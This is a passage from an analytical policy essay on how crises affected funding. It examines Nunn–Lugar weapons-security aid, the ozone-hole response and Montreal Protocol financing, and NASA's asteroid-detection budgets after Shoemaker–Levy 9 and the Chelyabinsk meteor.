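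Ukraine and Kazakhstan had fewer missiles to destroy than Russia but much less ability to destroy them, and GAO judged that American help appeared crucial there. But of the $49.5 million that the Pentagon had paid out by June 1994, $46.5 million was for Russia, about $30,000 for Ukraine and nothing for Kazakhstan. These totals leave out the cranes, vehicles and tools that the Pentagon had by then sent in response to an emergency request from Ukraine, which used them in returning warheads to Russia.

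The charge about Chechnya is weak for the programme's first years. The United States supplied goods and services instead of cash, and six months before the war started in December 1994, it had spent less than $50 million on Russia. That was too little to make much difference to whether Russia fought.

The programme's defenders rely mainly on what happened afterwards. Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus had all given up their nuclear weapons by 1996. NTI's October 2012 tally credits the programme with deactivating 7,610 warheads and destroying 902 intercontinental missiles. The National Security Archive, a research group that collects government documents, calls it "a towering success", though it does so in a project supported by Nunn and his organization. These totals do not show how many weapons Russia would have destroyed without help, so the critics' point about Russia remains unanswered.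 The broader claim that the programme was a waste is harder to defend, because the three smaller republics no longer had warheads to lose or sell. The Cato Institute was right that the money had achieved little in the first two years, but it was too early to conclude that the programme would achieve little overall.

### How far the foundations shaped the law

Charitable foundations had paid for much of the research behind the law. Carnegie had been making grants on avoiding nuclear war since 1983, and in 1989 the MacArthur Foundation gave $5 million to the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. With this support, researchers at Brookings, Harvard and Stanford developed an idea they called cooperative security, in which the United States and the Soviet Union would help each other secure and reduce their arsenals. The foundations also paid for meetings where Nunn and Lugar got to know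 the researchers.

Soskis explains why people credit the foundations with the law itself. Congress would not support the Nunn–Aspin plan to help the Soviets. Senators then heard about a foundation-funded study, and days later the Senate voted for a similar plan by a huge majority. The failed plan works a little like the control group in an experiment. Soskis adds that several senators changed their votes, but according to the accounts he quotes, the sponsors withdrew the first plan, so the change may have been in what senators said they would support. The comparison is also weaker than an experiment because Lugar joined and the plan shrank in the same few days.

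Soskis could not establish how much of the study ended up in the law, or whether the researchers would have done the same work with only their universities' support. Nunn and Lugar were considering similar legislation before Carter briefed them, he notes, and Carter and Perry wrote that the senators' aides were already working on such a scheme. Lugar later suggested that warnings from Russian leaders had prompted the law. Soskis accepts that the Soviet visitors conveyed the urgency but is not convinced that they persuaded the senators to present the plan as national security, because American researchers were already describing it that way.

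He concludes that Nunn might well have passed a similar bill without the study, but almost certainly not as quickly. That seems fair to me, and it credits the foundations with speeding up the bill rather than with the idea of helping the Soviets. By the time of the coup, they had spent years making sure senators knew whom to ask. Hamburg could arrange a meeting within six days of the first plan's failure because the people he invited had been attending the same seminars for years.

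It is harder to judge how much the speed mattered. Soskis suggests that a delay might have decided whether nuclear material stayed secure. The Pentagon's record makes that doubtful for the first year, when the programme delivered little more than blankets and a few sets of emergency equipment. But the law gave American negotiators something to offer, and their talks led to four agreements, which the two presidents signed in June 1992. If Congress had adjourned for the year without acting, those talks would probably have started later or achieved less.

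### What the coup caused

The coup drew attention to an existing danger and also made it worse, because a state that had kept close control of its weapons for decades was now breaking up. The increased danger alone would have justified more spending, so the case is weaker evidence than it first appears that a shock can release money for a long-neglected threat.

The crisis also made the Soviet government willing to accept American help. Congress began its list of reasons for the law by noting that Gorbachev had asked the West to help dismantle nuclear weapons. A few years earlier, Moscow probably would not have let the Pentagon equip its weapons trains, so before 1991 there was probably nothing for Congress to fund.

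The sources on Nunn–Lugar describe years of research and private worry but no request for this money before August 1991, so the coup did not overturn an earlier refusal. The only refusal came in November, three months after the coup, when Congress turned down a plan that included everything the later law would pay for. On this evidence, the coup was necessary for the law but not sufficient.

The preparation mostly decided when the law passed and what it covered. Carter's study took six months and came out in November, so it must have begun around May, before the coup. One of his Harvard colleagues later said that Nunn's interest had sped up the work and sharpened its focus, so the event also improved the preparation. Without the study, Nunn could still have drawn on his own staff, the Soviet visitors and a frightening conversation with Gorbachev. He would probably have won some programme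 in 1992, but by then the Soviet Union no longer existed, and he would have had to persuade his colleagues to pay four new governments instead of one.

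## The Antarctic ozone hole and the money that followed it

The Soviet coup led Congress to release defence money within four months, but the ozone hole led to little new public spending. In response to the hole, governments banned a family of chemicals on which whole industries depended. The US Treasury collected more from a tax on the chemicals than it paid into the international fund for replacing them. The companies that made or used the chemicals, and their customers, bore most of the cost.

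### Eleven years of warnings

Most ozone, a form of oxygen, lies more than six miles up, where it absorbs ultraviolet radiation that damages DNA and can cause skin cancer. In 1973 two University of Michigan scientists theorized that chlorine at that height could destroy ozone in a chain reaction lasting decades, but they knew of no large source of chlorine there. A year later Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, of the University of California, Irvine, identified chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) as such a source. Manufacturers used CFCs in spray cans, refrigerators and foam, and to clean circuit boards, because they were cheap, stable and harmless to touch or breathe. They were so stable that nothing in the lower atmosphere broke them down, so they drifted upwards until radiation split them and released their chlorine.

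Richard Benedick, who later became the chief US negotiator on ozone, recalls that the American consumer market for CFC sprays collapsed between 1976 and 1978, before any regulation (Benedick (2001), in *Science, Policy, and Environment in the 21st Century*). In 1977 Congress let the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) regulate any substance that "may reasonably be anticipated" to harm the ozone layer and so endanger health, which meant the agency didn't have to prove the harm first. The EPA then banned CFCs in most sprays, a group of products that Militello (2019), in *The Battle of Montreal*, values at $3 billion.

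The American ban held worldwide CFC emissions level for a few years. They rose again in the early 1980s because manufacturers kept finding other uses for the chemicals. By then the European Community had become the largest producer, and it ignored the UN's requests for limits. Many people thought the problem had gone away.

In March 1985 twenty governments signed the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer, which committed them to research, monitoring and cooperation but did not limit any chemical. At the last moment, the United States and its allies won a resolution authorizing the UN Environment Programme to reopen talks and aim for a binding agreement in 1987. European industry opposed the resolution and many governments were unenthusiastic, but it set a target date for a treaty two months before British scientists reported the hole.

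### What the British found

The British Antarctic Survey had measured ozone at its Halley station since the 1950s, using an instrument that records how much ultraviolet light reaches the ground. *The story behind the discovery of the ozone hole*, published by the British government's research funding body, UKRI, describes how Jonathan Shanklin, a young physicist, joined the Survey in 1977 and took on a backlog of handwritten readings. For an open day, he decided to compare the latest figures with those from a decade earlier. He expected them to match, which would reassure visitors that spray cans and the supersonic airliner Concorde were doing no harm.

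Ozone over Halley had been falling every spring since the late 1970s, and by 1984 the layer was about two-thirds as thick as in earlier decades. Shanklin, Joe Farman and Brian Gardiner published the finding in *Nature* in May 1985. They had hesitated because the numbers seemed too fantastic, according to Benedick's testimony to a Senate committee, *The Case of the Montreal Protocol* (2005).

Scientists learned more from the ozone hole than they would from another flood or asteroid impact, because the Halley readings showed that their models were wrong. The models had predicted no global ozone loss for at least twenty years at existing emissions, and none had predicted a collapse over Antarctica. Thirty years of measurements over the middle latitudes had also found no significant decline.

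Benedick attributes the surprise to a threshold. Chlorine over Antarctica had risen from a natural level of 0.6 parts per billion to more than three times that without any visible effect on ozone. The spring losses began once it passed about two parts per billion. A government that had planned for slow, proportionate damage now had reason to fear sudden damage elsewhere, and it could not tell where the next threshold lay. That justified a large increase in concern, even though nobody yet knew what had caused the hole and some scientists suspected natural changes in air circulation.

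The news also spread more slowly than people now remember. Farman recalled that the paper drew little immediate attention from scientists or the press, although UKRI describes it as a considerable shock to the world. Reaction came in the autumn, when NASA produced satellite maps showing that the loss covered the whole continent. In October 1985 the US embassy in London invited Farman to meet Robert Watson, a British chemist working for NASA, who wanted to share the maps. The *New York Times* printed one on November 7. NASA's scientists had used strong bands of colour, which made a steep decline look like a hole with an edge, although some ozone always remained inside it. The hole therefore became a focusing event in the autumn of 1985, not in May.

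### Signed in 1987, proved in 1988

Formal talks began in December 1986 and took nine months (National Security Archive, 2024). Governments signed the Montreal Protocol on September 16, 1987. It covered five CFCs and three halons (bromine compounds used in fire extinguishers). Its main requirement was to halve production and consumption of the CFCs from 1986 levels by 1999 (EARTH Magazine, *Benchmarks*).

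Proof that chlorine was causing the hole came after governments had signed the Montreal Protocol. American scientists had gone to Antarctica in 1986 and found signs that chlorine was responsible, and a paper in *Nature* at the end of July 1987 said that their observations left little doubt. A larger expedition was under way while diplomats in Montreal settled the last compromises. David Fahey, a US government scientist who took part, told Chemnick (2022), in *How the Montreal Protocol helped save the climate*, that governments had "basically" signed "without knowing for sure" what was causing the hole. The expedition's first results, announced on September 30, showed high levels of active chlorine and the worst seasonal ozone loss so far.

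In March 1988 an international panel published its review of all the measurements, including those from the 1987 flights. The panel concluded that CFCs and halons were indisputably responsible for the Antarctic losses. It also found that ozone had declined by small but significant amounts over North America, Europe, the Soviet Union, China and Japan between 1969 and 1986. Benedick points out that the treaty's limits rested on models that had failed to predict either kind of loss, so the models were probably underestimating future losses. Merely holding chlorine at its current level would have made the Antarctic hole permanent.

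Governments meeting in London in June 1990 replaced the 50 percent cut with a complete phase-out and added more chemicals. The list of controlled chemicals eventually grew from eight to more than ninety.

Popular accounts often reverse this order. Militello, for example, writes that the 1985 paper proved the Molina–Rowland hypothesis. The paper reported the ozone loss and proposed a chemical explanation, but the evidence that settled the question came two to three years later.

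### Whether the hole changed the treaty

The people best placed to know dispute that the hole prompted the treaty. In *Ozone Diplomacy*, Benedick wrote that the negotiators deliberately left the hole out of their discussions because no theory could explain it. He told the Senate in 2005 that most scientists regarded it at the time as "an anomaly". He called the treaty preventive action, not a response to harmful events. Edward Parson studied the records of the talks and found nothing that contradicted this. The American delegation also had a tactical reason to leave the hole out. If they had used the hole to justify the treaty, and it had turned out to have a natural cause, opponents could have attacked the whole agreement.

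Robert Reinstein, the US negotiator for the treaty's main article on controls, remembered it differently. In an oral history published by ADST, an American association that records diplomats' memories, he called the discovery "one of the big events affecting the negotiations". Watson showed delegates pictures of the hole in Montreal, and one of them later compared the effect to a trial in which the judge strikes a remark from the record after the jury has heard it. The two accounts are compatible, because negotiators can keep a subject out of the text and still be thinking about it.

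The hole helped turn a complicated chemical theory into news. American public television broadcast a documentary about it in February 1987, and the film aired in Britain on September 3, days before the last round of negotiations. Grundmann (2002), in *Transnational Policy Networks and the Role of Advocacy Scientists*, argues that rising public concern did much more to bring about controls than the official scientific assessments. American environmental groups campaigned so effectively in Britain that in April 1987 the British government asked the State Department to restrain them. Winfried Lang, an Austrian diplomat at the talks, recalled that the US delegation used the media to raise expectations and put pressure on the Europeans, but he could not say whether they gave way for that reason or because they had rethought the risk themselves.

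Grundmann counted eight articles on ozone in the *New York Times* in the weeks before Montreal and only two in the German press. These figures fit the idea that public attention made Washington keener to act than Europe, but they support it less than they seem to. West Germany had been one of the few Community members to help the resolution through at Vienna in 1985, so its government had not needed much newspaper pressure. Even in the United States, ozone got far less coverage than the Challenger explosion or Chernobyl.

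The United States also wanted a treaty for reasons unrelated to Antarctica. American companies had already given up CFC sprays, and the EPA had the power to restrict the companies further at home. ADST's *From Domestic Pains to Global Gains* describes how Suzanne Butcher, a State Department official, saw that American industry might accept limits if foreign competitors faced them too. In September 1986 the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, a lobby of about 500 producers and users formed to oppose regulation, announced that it would accept international controls. By November the administration had agreed on a negotiating position that called for a freeze and then a cut of about 95 percent. Some officials tried to reverse this position in 1987, arguing among other things that people could wear hats and sunglasses. The resulting ridicule helped persuade President Reagan to support strong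 controls.

Several institutions credit the hole with a much larger role in the treaty. The International Institute for Sustainable Development, a Canadian think tank, writes that the discovery "spurred on" the move from a convention that set no limits on ozone-depleting chemicals to a treaty that did (IISD's *Healing the Ozone Layer Through Diplomacy*). UKRI says that the research "led directly" to the Montreal Protocol. Only the consultancy Deloitte has tried to quantify the effect. It estimated in 2015 that without the British work the discovery would have come five to ten years later and delayed the treaty. *Ozone hole* (2023), from NERC, the British council that funds environmental research, reports that the earlier treaty was worth between £6.1 billion and £11.2 billion to the United Kingdom, mostly in avoided skin cancer and crop damage.

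NERC commissioned that estimate and had paid for the discovery, so it had an interest in a large number. The estimate depends on how long anyone else would have taken to find the hole, which is uncertain. Benedick says that American and Japanese satellites had missed it because their software rejected readings so far below the range the models predicted. Yet by late 1984 a NASA group had made experimental maps of falling ozone in the southern hemisphere, which suggests that the Americans were perhaps a year or two behind. The estimate also assumes that a later discovery would have delayed the treaty by as long, which is questionable because governments had set 1987 as the target before they heard of the hole.

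Benedick also has a stake in the argument, because a treaty that owed little to a shock reflects well on the diplomats who negotiated it. Reinstein's recollection is harder to discount, since he was in the same delegation and had the same reason to credit diplomacy.

Some treaty would probably have followed Vienna without the discovery of the hole, possibly later and with smaller cuts. The discovery had more influence after 1987. Scientists went to Antarctica because of it, and their results helped turn a 50 percent cut into a ban within three years. The 1988 panel's evidence of thinner ozone over the northern continents also contributed to the ban, and it came from long records that did not depend on the Halley measurements.

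### The money for research

The first public money went to finding out what the hole was. NERC spent £14.1 million on ozone monitoring between 1957 and 2015, an average of about £240,000 a year, and for most of the first three decades the readings showed nothing alarming. Such spending is among the easiest to cut, because until the late 1970s an official could have pointed out that monitoring had found no problem.

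The discovery may have embarrassed the British government and led it to cut the discoverers' funding. Benedick says that in 1985 the government, which opposed strong controls, stopped financing the mission that had found the hole, and that the US Chemical Manufacturers Association paid instead. The American companies hoped that controls would prove unnecessary, but they wanted an answer either way so that they could plan. Benedick gives no sum, and NERC's total shows no gap, so his account of the British motive rests on his word.

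The United States already had the money and people to study the ozone hole. NASA and the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration had begun an international ozone assessment in 1984 that occupied about 150 scientists for more than a year. They could therefore send an expedition in 1986, little more than a year after the *Nature* paper. In 1987 they sent balloons, a DC-8 equipped as a laboratory and a converted U-2 spy plane that flew into the hole. The flights cost roughly $10 million.

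That is a small sum compared with the $400 million that Congress let the Pentagon transfer to help secure and dismantle Soviet weapons, and it paid for the evidence behind the phase-out. The work went quickly because it drew on existing programmes. Scientists had been studying the problem since the 1970s and already had instruments, aircraft and a theory to test. Similarly, Ashton Carter's group at Harvard had a study ready when the Soviet Union began to break up.

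### The fund for poorer countries

In 1987 the industrialized countries accounted for about 90 percent of CFC consumption and almost all production. Few poorer countries took part in the talks. An Indian diplomat told Benedick that ozone was a "rich man's problem" and needed a "rich man's solution". The Protocol gave developing countries ten extra years to comply and threatened trade restrictions against countries that stayed out, partly to stop South Korea and others from taking over markets that its members would have to leave.

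These terms did not satisfy China or India. Both expected to make far more refrigerators, and if they used CFCs, they could cancel much of what the rich countries achieved. The decision to abolish CFCs rather than halve them made funding more urgent, because poorer countries would have to buy substitutes and new equipment from the companies that had sold them the old kind. They asked for a separate fund with new money, so that donors could not relabel aid they were already giving.

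The administration of President George H. W. Bush at first opposed a new fund, telling other governments in May 1990 that the World Bank could do the job with money it already had. John Sununu, the White House chief of staff, worried that if rich countries paid poor ones to stop using CFCs, they might also have to pay them to burn less coal and oil, which would cost far more. Members of Congress, allied governments and American chemical companies all objected, and the White House reversed its position in June, shortly before the London meeting. Governments then wrote into the agreement that the fund did not prejudge arrangements for other environmental problems.

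The Multilateral Fund had a budget of $160 million for its first three years, with up to $80 million more if China and India joined. The United States agreed to pay a quarter, or $40 million to $60 million over the three years ($13 million to $20 million a year). Benedick calls the Multilateral Fund the first global environmental fund, and donors have renewed it periodically since.

The fund does not fit the claim that a shock makes governments pay for something they had long refused to fund. It came five years after the discovery, and officials had not spent those years seeking the money, because there was no need for it until a treaty existed. The White House refused for only a few weeks, then gave way to pressure from allies and industry rather than to any new event. There was also a commercial motive, since American chemical companies were developing substitutes and stood to gain if the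 rest of the world had to switch.

The ozone hole still contributed to the funding, although its discovery in 1985 had no visible effect on the next year's foreign aid budget. Without the Antarctic results, governments would probably not have agreed so soon to phase out CFCs, and without a phase-out China and India would have had a weaker case for help.

### A tax on the chemicals

In 1989, before the London meeting, Congress on its own initiative passed a budget law that taxed ozone-depleting chemicals from January 1, 1990, at a base rate of $1.37 a pound. The tax on each chemical was the base rate multiplied by the chemical's power to destroy ozone compared with CFC-11, one of the most common CFCs. For example, the tax on a chemical that did 80 percent as much damage per pound was 80 percent of the base rate, or about $1.10. The base rate was to rise over time, and a 1992 law raised it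 faster, to $3.35 in 1993 and $5.35 in 1995.

The tax gave users a reason to switch sooner than the treaty required. Congress also used it to raise revenue for reducing the federal deficit and to capture some of the windfall that CFC producers stood to gain. The EPA's production limits were about to make CFCs scarce, which would have let the few companies allowed to make them raise prices without any increase in their costs.

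Americans were still using several hundred million pounds of CFCs a year when the tax began, so it raised hundreds of millions of dollars a year. At the first rate, the tax on about 44 million pounds of CFC-11 would have covered the largest US contribution to the Multilateral Fund for all three years. The revenue went into the general budget, and Congress did not set it aside for ozone.

A shock can therefore lead to new government revenue instead of the new spending people usually look for. Ozone policy gave the Treasury a new source of income, unlike the Soviet collapse, which added to the Pentagon's expenses.

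### What the companies paid

The EPA estimated in 1988 that the cuts agreed at Montreal would cost the United States about $21 billion by 2075. This is 350 times the most the country could owe the Multilateral Fund in the fund's first three years, although the two figures cover very different periods. The agency estimated the benefits, mainly from preventing cancer in Americans, at trillions of dollars. Almost none of the $21 billion was to come from the federal budget.

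Companies and their customers bore costs that do not appear in government appropriations. Chemical companies had to close plants, though the treaty let them shift production quotas between factories so that they could shut one completely instead of running several at a loss. Refrigerator makers had to use substitutes that were more expensive and at first slightly less efficient, so refrigerators needed thicker walls and more insulation. Car makers had to redesign their air conditioning, and electronics companies needed another way to clean circuit boards. AT&T and a small Florida company found a solvent derived from citrus fruit. Buyers paid part of the cost through the prices of cars and refrigerators, and few of them would have noticed.

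Benedick says the costs were much lower than predicted. He credits the certainty the treaty created, because companies that knew the CFC market would shrink had a reason to invest in alternatives. Four months after the signing, several hundred industry representatives attended a trade fair for substitutes in Washington. Benedick was defending his own treaty and gives no total cost, but governments brought the phase-out forward several times, which they probably would not have done if each step had been ruinously expensive.

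Regulation also avoids some of the obstacles that hold back spending. A production limit stays in force without a yearly vote until it is repealed, and a politician who supports one need not defend spending on prevention, which earned no votes in Healy and Malhotra's study. The Senate approved the Montreal Protocol unanimously.

This route was open because a few companies made the dangerous product and some of them expected to sell its replacement. Imperial Chemical Industries, the main British producer, had no substitutes ready, and Reinstein thought this explained much of Europe's resistance. Governments had no comparable industry to regulate when securing Soviet warheads or addressing the asteroid threat, so public budgets had to cover the cost.

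## Shoemaker–Levy 9, Chelyabinsk and the budget for finding asteroids

Unlike the phase-out of CFCs, the search for dangerous asteroids depends on public money. In the United States, Congress votes on that money each year as part of NASA's budget. Most of any new money after Shoemaker–Levy 9 in 1994 and the Chelyabinsk meteor in 2013 would have gone through one small NASA programme, so we can use a single series of budget figures to examine the effect of both events. In the mid-1990s the programme cost $1 million to $1.5 million a year. For 2026 Congress provided $300 million for one asteroid-hunting telescope.

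### Studies before the comet

Congress took an interest in asteroids years before Shoemaker–Levy 9 hit Jupiter. In March 1989 an asteroid about 0.3 miles across passed within 430,000 miles of the Earth, and astronomers found it only after its closest approach. According to the House Science Committee's briefing paper *Near-Earth Objects* (2007), Congress told NASA in 1990 to hold two workshops, one on detecting such objects and one on intercepting them.

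David Morrison, an astronomer at NASA's Ames Research Center, chaired the detection group. In 1992 it proposed the Spaceguard Survey, an international set of telescopes that would find most of the objects large enough to threaten civilization. Little came of the proposal. *U.S. Congressional Hearings and Statements* (Morrison 2008) quotes 1991 and 1994 statements in which the House science committee argued that a large impact was very unlikely but would be so destructive that assessing the threat was "only prudent".

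Before the comet hit Jupiter, asteroid detection already had a proposal and a sponsor in George Brown, a California Democrat who chaired the House science committee and had pressed the executive branch about asteroids for years.

### The vote during the impacts

The fragments of Shoemaker–Levy 9 struck Jupiter over about a week in July 1994, with hundreds of times the energy of all the world's nuclear weapons. That week, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Cosmic Collision Has Earthlings Looking Skyward*, Brown's committee voted to require NASA to find and catalogue, within ten years, every comet and asteroid more than about half a mile wide that crosses the Earth's path.

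Eugene Shoemaker, who had helped discover the comet, told the newspaper that an object of that size might hit Jupiter once in 1,000 years and Earth once in 100 million. Scientists disagreed about whether such a rare danger deserved public money. Gregory Canavan, of Los Alamos National Laboratory, estimated that a warning system of small telescopes might cost about $10 million a year and active defences another $50 million. Mark Sykes, an astronomer at the University of Arizona, said he worried more about a car wreck or a bad can of Spam. Morrison had calculated that an impact that could kill a quarter of humanity happens about once in 500,000 years. That gives each person a one in 2 million chance of dying this way in any year, or about one in 20,000 over a lifetime, close to an American's risk of dying in an air crash. He admitted that his colleagues thought it "absolutely crazy" to spend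 government money on something so rare.

In August NASA appointed eight people, with Shoemaker as chairman, to write the plan that Brown's committee wanted. NASA had to submit it by February 1, 1995, with estimated budgets for 1996 to 2000. The vote had not committed Congress to paying for a survey.

### What NASA did with the plan

Shoemaker's group published its plan in June 1995, four months after the deadline. It recommended two new telescopes with two-metre mirrors, better detectors for smaller existing ones, and money for handling the data. The first five years would cost $24 million and each later year about $3.5 million, or roughly $60 million over 15 years. In that time, astronomers would find 90 percent of the near-Earth objects a kilometre or more across. With substantial help from the Air Force and other countries, they could finish in ten years.

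NASA did not provide the money and instead made asteroid searches compete with other research on scientific merit. The winning searches together received $1 million to $1.5 million a year. Searches were bound to do badly in this competition because finding one more asteroid adds little to science, even if a full list adds much to safety. Spacewatch, an Arizona project that had found more near-Earth objects than any other, got only about a quarter of its funding from NASA and most of the rest from private donors. In 1997 astronomers were finding new objects at barely a tenth of the rate the plan required.

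Dana Rohrabacher, a California Republican who chaired the House space subcommittee, held a hearing in May 1998 and accused NASA of not "walking the talk". According to *Asteroids*, Cherry's (1998) summary of the session for NASA's legislative affairs office, he complained that NASA had no trouble finding $50 million for the vice president's project to transmit pictures of the Earth into people's homes, but could not find a few million to look for asteroids. Ralph Hall, a Texas Democrat, asked whether there had to be a calamity before anyone took the subject seriously.

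Carl Pilcher, NASA's science director for solar system exploration, replied that the agency had reviewed the programme in 1997, found the funding inadequate and doubled it to $3 million. He said NASA was following all of the group's recommendations except for a dedicated two-metre telescope, because upgrades to existing telescopes could do the job. Canavan thought the budget was still at least a third too low. If NASA spent $1.5 million a year in 1996 and 1997 and $3 million a year from 1998 to 2000, the total was $12 million, half of what Shoemaker's group had proposed for the first five years.

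The increase came more than three years after the comet, but neither of two more recent events can have started it. In March 1998 newspapers around the world reported that a mile-wide asteroid might hit the Earth in 2028, and astronomers withdrew the warning the next day. The film *Deep Impact* opened that May. NASA had begun its review in 1997, and its request for 1999, which was due in February 1998, already contained money for four more cameras.

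The comet's main effect was a plan with a target that Congress could hold NASA to. SpacePolicyOnline describes the target as a 1998 order from Congress, but by the time of the hearing NASA had already put it in its strategic plan, under pressure from a committee that had been asking for it since 1994. NASA then opened a Near-Earth Object Program Office at its Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California.

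The survey succeeded on a small budget. By December 2006 astronomers had found 701 of an estimated 1,100 objects a kilometre or more across. NASA missed its 2008 deadline for finding 90 percent of them, but passed that mark well before 2017. Rohrabacher was right that NASA had neglected the plan from 1995 to 1997, but Pilcher was also right that the new telescopes were unnecessary.

### An order without money

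The comet plan covered only objects that could cause a global disaster. Smaller objects are far more numerous and can destroy a region. In 2004 astronomers discovered Apophis, an asteroid about 300 metres across that will pass closer to the Earth in 2029 than some satellites. The next year Congress passed the George E. Brown, Jr. Near-Earth Object Survey Act, which lowered the survey's size limit to 140 metres and set the 2020 deadline. It also made the search one of NASA's official duties and required the agency to recommend a method and a budget.

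NASA replied in March 2007 with a list of options, but it did not recommend one or estimate what a recommended option would cost. It wrote that it "cannot initiate a new program at this time" because of budget constraints, and it planned to spend $4.1 million a year until 2012. About $3 million of that paid for search teams and telescopes, $500,000 for studies at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, and $400,000 for the Minor Planet Center in Massachusetts, which calculates asteroid orbits. Scientists planning a large new telescope, now the Vera C. Rubin Observatory in Chile, estimated that they could complete the survey in 12 years for about $125 million, or a little over $10 million a year.

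### Asteroids as a destination for astronauts

The first large increase came when NASA found another use for asteroids. Casey Dreier, head of space policy at the Planetary Society, which campaigns for space exploration, compared NASA's requests with what it received. The amounts below are in millions of dollars, and the last column shows what else was happening.

| Fiscal year | Requested | Received | Circumstances |
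|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 3.7 | 3.7 | |
| 2010 | 3.8 | 5.8 | |
| 2011 | 20.8 | 7.8 | NASA plans to send astronauts beyond the Moon |
| 2012 | 20.4 | 20.4 | |
| 2013 | 20.5 | 20.5 | Meteor explodes over Chelyabinsk |
| 2014 | 40.5 | 40.5 | NASA proposes to move an asteroid |
| 2015 | 40.0 | 40.0 | First request prepared wholly after the meteor |
| 2016 | 50.0 | 50.0 | |
| 2017 | 50.0 | 60.0 | Congress adds money |
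| 2018 | 50.0 | 76.0 | Congress adds more |
| 2019 | 150.0 | 157.0 | NASA requests money for a deflection test |

In 2009 a White House review committee called NASA's programme to return astronauts to the Moon "unsustainable" and suggested a near-Earth asteroid as an alternative destination. A few months later the administration cancelled the Moon programme and asked for more than five times as much money to find asteroids. NASA told Congress that it would look for objects that "may be destinations and resources for our exploration of the solar system". It also cited an early 2010 report by the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, explaining what larger budgets would achieve.

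The 2014 request followed the same pattern. NASA proposed the Asteroid Redirect Mission, in which a robotic spacecraft would bring a small asteroid into orbit around the Moon for astronauts to visit. NASA first had to find a suitable asteroid, and it told Congress that a larger search would help.

Dreier later extended the series to 2023, when spending reached $137.8 million, about 42 times the $3.3 million spent in 2008. In The Planetary Society's *How Planetary Defense Grew More Than 4000% in 15 Years*, he lists close approaches and impacts alongside the laws and budgets that followed them. Shoemaker–Levy 9 and Apophis each preceded a new instruction from Congress, but budget requests stayed at about $4 million a year after the 2005 law. He concludes that external events drive policy, while events inside NASA drive funding.

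Agencies write budget justifications to persuade Congress, so NASA's references to astronauts show which argument it expected to work but do not prove that astronauts were the reason for the increases. Dreier's method also makes it easy to match an increase to a project, because a large agency always has one under way that the increase could serve. His case is strongest for 2011, because no impact or close approach had drawn much attention in the year or so before that request.

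### The meteor over Chelyabinsk

On February 15, 2013, an object 17 to 20 metres across exploded 23 kilometres above Russia with the energy of a 450-kiloton nuclear weapon. It came from the direction of the Sun, and nobody detected it in advance. The shock wave shattered windows across Chelyabinsk, and the flying glass caused most of the injuries. Early reports gave about 1,500 injured, while Physics Today's *Effort in asteroid defense under way despite funding constraints* (2017) gives more than 1,600. Nobody died, but the injured overwhelmed the region's hospitals.

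Committees in both chambers of Congress held hearings within weeks of the Chelyabinsk meteor. Charles Bolden, NASA's administrator, told the House science committee that if astronomers found a similar object three weeks before it hit, the best advice would be to pray.

An international warning network also followed. As in 1994, the event helped a proposal that was almost ready. Governments had been preparing the network for years, and experts working through the United Nations committee on outer space were already finishing their recommendations when the meteor exploded. The General Assembly welcomed the recommendations that December. The network linked existing observatories and cost little.

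The meteor also led scientists to reconsider the risk from small objects. That November a team led by Peter Brown, a Canadian meteor physicist, argued in *Nature* that objects tens of metres across might strike the Earth up to ten times as often as telescope surveys had suggested. But Congress had ordered NASA to find objects of 140 metres or more. Lindley Johnson, who ran NASA's planetary defence work, estimated in 2017 that there were well over 10 million objects between 20 and 70 metres across, and astronomers had found less than 1 percent of the smaller ones. A full catalogue was not feasible, so the higher strike estimate mainly strengthened the case for short-term warning, which cost far less.

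Russian weapons laboratories asked their American counterparts for help in preventing another asteroid strike. Don Cook, who directed defence programmes at the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), arranged for the agency's laboratories to take part. Some staff at the National Security Council resisted because they suspected the laboratories wanted a pretext to resume nuclear testing. They dropped their objections after the NNSA and NASA signed an agreement that put NASA in charge. The work with Russia ended in 2014 after Russia annexed Crimea, but the American work continued and grew.

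Dreier counts only NASA's spending, so his figures leave out whatever the weapons laboratories spent. Nobody seems to know how much that was. In 2017 an NNSA spokesperson could not give a figure and said the work was part of the laboratories' normal programme. One NNSA official said modelling asteroid strikes trained young scientists in physics that also matters for weapons, so the laboratories had their own reasons for doing it.

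### Whether the meteor raised the budget

The budget calendar supports Dreier's point that the White House had decided to double the 2014 request before the meteor exploded. NASA's proposal for that year was due in September 2012, five months before the explosion. The request reached Congress about two months late, so officials had time to change the amount after the explosion. But a last-minute change prompted by the meteor would not explain why NASA gave the mission to retrieve an asteroid as the reason for the increase.

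The 2015 request is a better test of the Chelyabinsk meteor's effect. On the usual calendar, officials began preparing it around April 2013, when the meteor was recent news and Congress had just held its hearings. They asked for $40 million, slightly less than the year before, and Congress did not add to it. In 2016 the total rose by $10 million, but $6.4 million of the total went to a planned spacecraft that would test whether a collision could deflect an asteroid. By 2018 the search for asteroids was receiving $35 million, less than in 2014.

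The meteor may still have protected the doubled request from cuts by Congress. For 2011 Congress had provided little more than a third of what NASA asked for, and for 2014 it provided the full amount. But it had also met the requests for 2012 and 2013 in full, and NASA and the White House had prepared both before the meteor. Dreier thinks the event did not hurt the effort but was probably not directly responsible for the increase. The figures for 2015 to 2018 support his second point more strongly than the evidence he gives.

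The meteor also affected how NASA organized the work, though less directly. In September 2014 NASA's inspector general reported that one full-time employee was overseeing the entire search, its research and its budget. According to NASA OIG's *Assessing NASA’s Strategy to Protect Earth from Hazardous Asteroids and Comets*, the 2014 report gave officials the justification they needed to set up the Planetary Defense Coordination Office in January 2016.

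The office existed by February 2017, when *Physics Today* described Johnson as its head, so accounts that say it began in 2019 are wrong. The later date probably comes from a change in the budget. In the 2018 fiscal year, NASA renamed the search programme "Planetary Defense" and moved it from a research account to its own budget line, and the first request for $150 million followed for 2019.

### A spacecraft to hit an asteroid

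Most of that $150 million was for the Double Asteroid Redirection Test, or DART, which would crash a spacecraft into a small moon orbiting an asteroid and measure how much the moon's path changed. DART received $98 million in 2019, which accounted for about 62 percent of planetary defence funding. Johnson had estimated that DART would cost about $250 million.

Congress started paying for DART before NASA formally asked for it. In 2017 and 2018 it gave planetary defence $36 million more than the White House had requested. Dreier infers that Congress took a sudden interest because DART would keep engineers employed at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory in Maryland, which was to manage the mission. The laboratory was finishing a spacecraft to study the Sun and had no other planetary missions in preparation. The timing fits, but Dreier offers no vote or letter that would prove the motive,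 and DART was also a cheap and useful experiment, which succeeded in September 2022.

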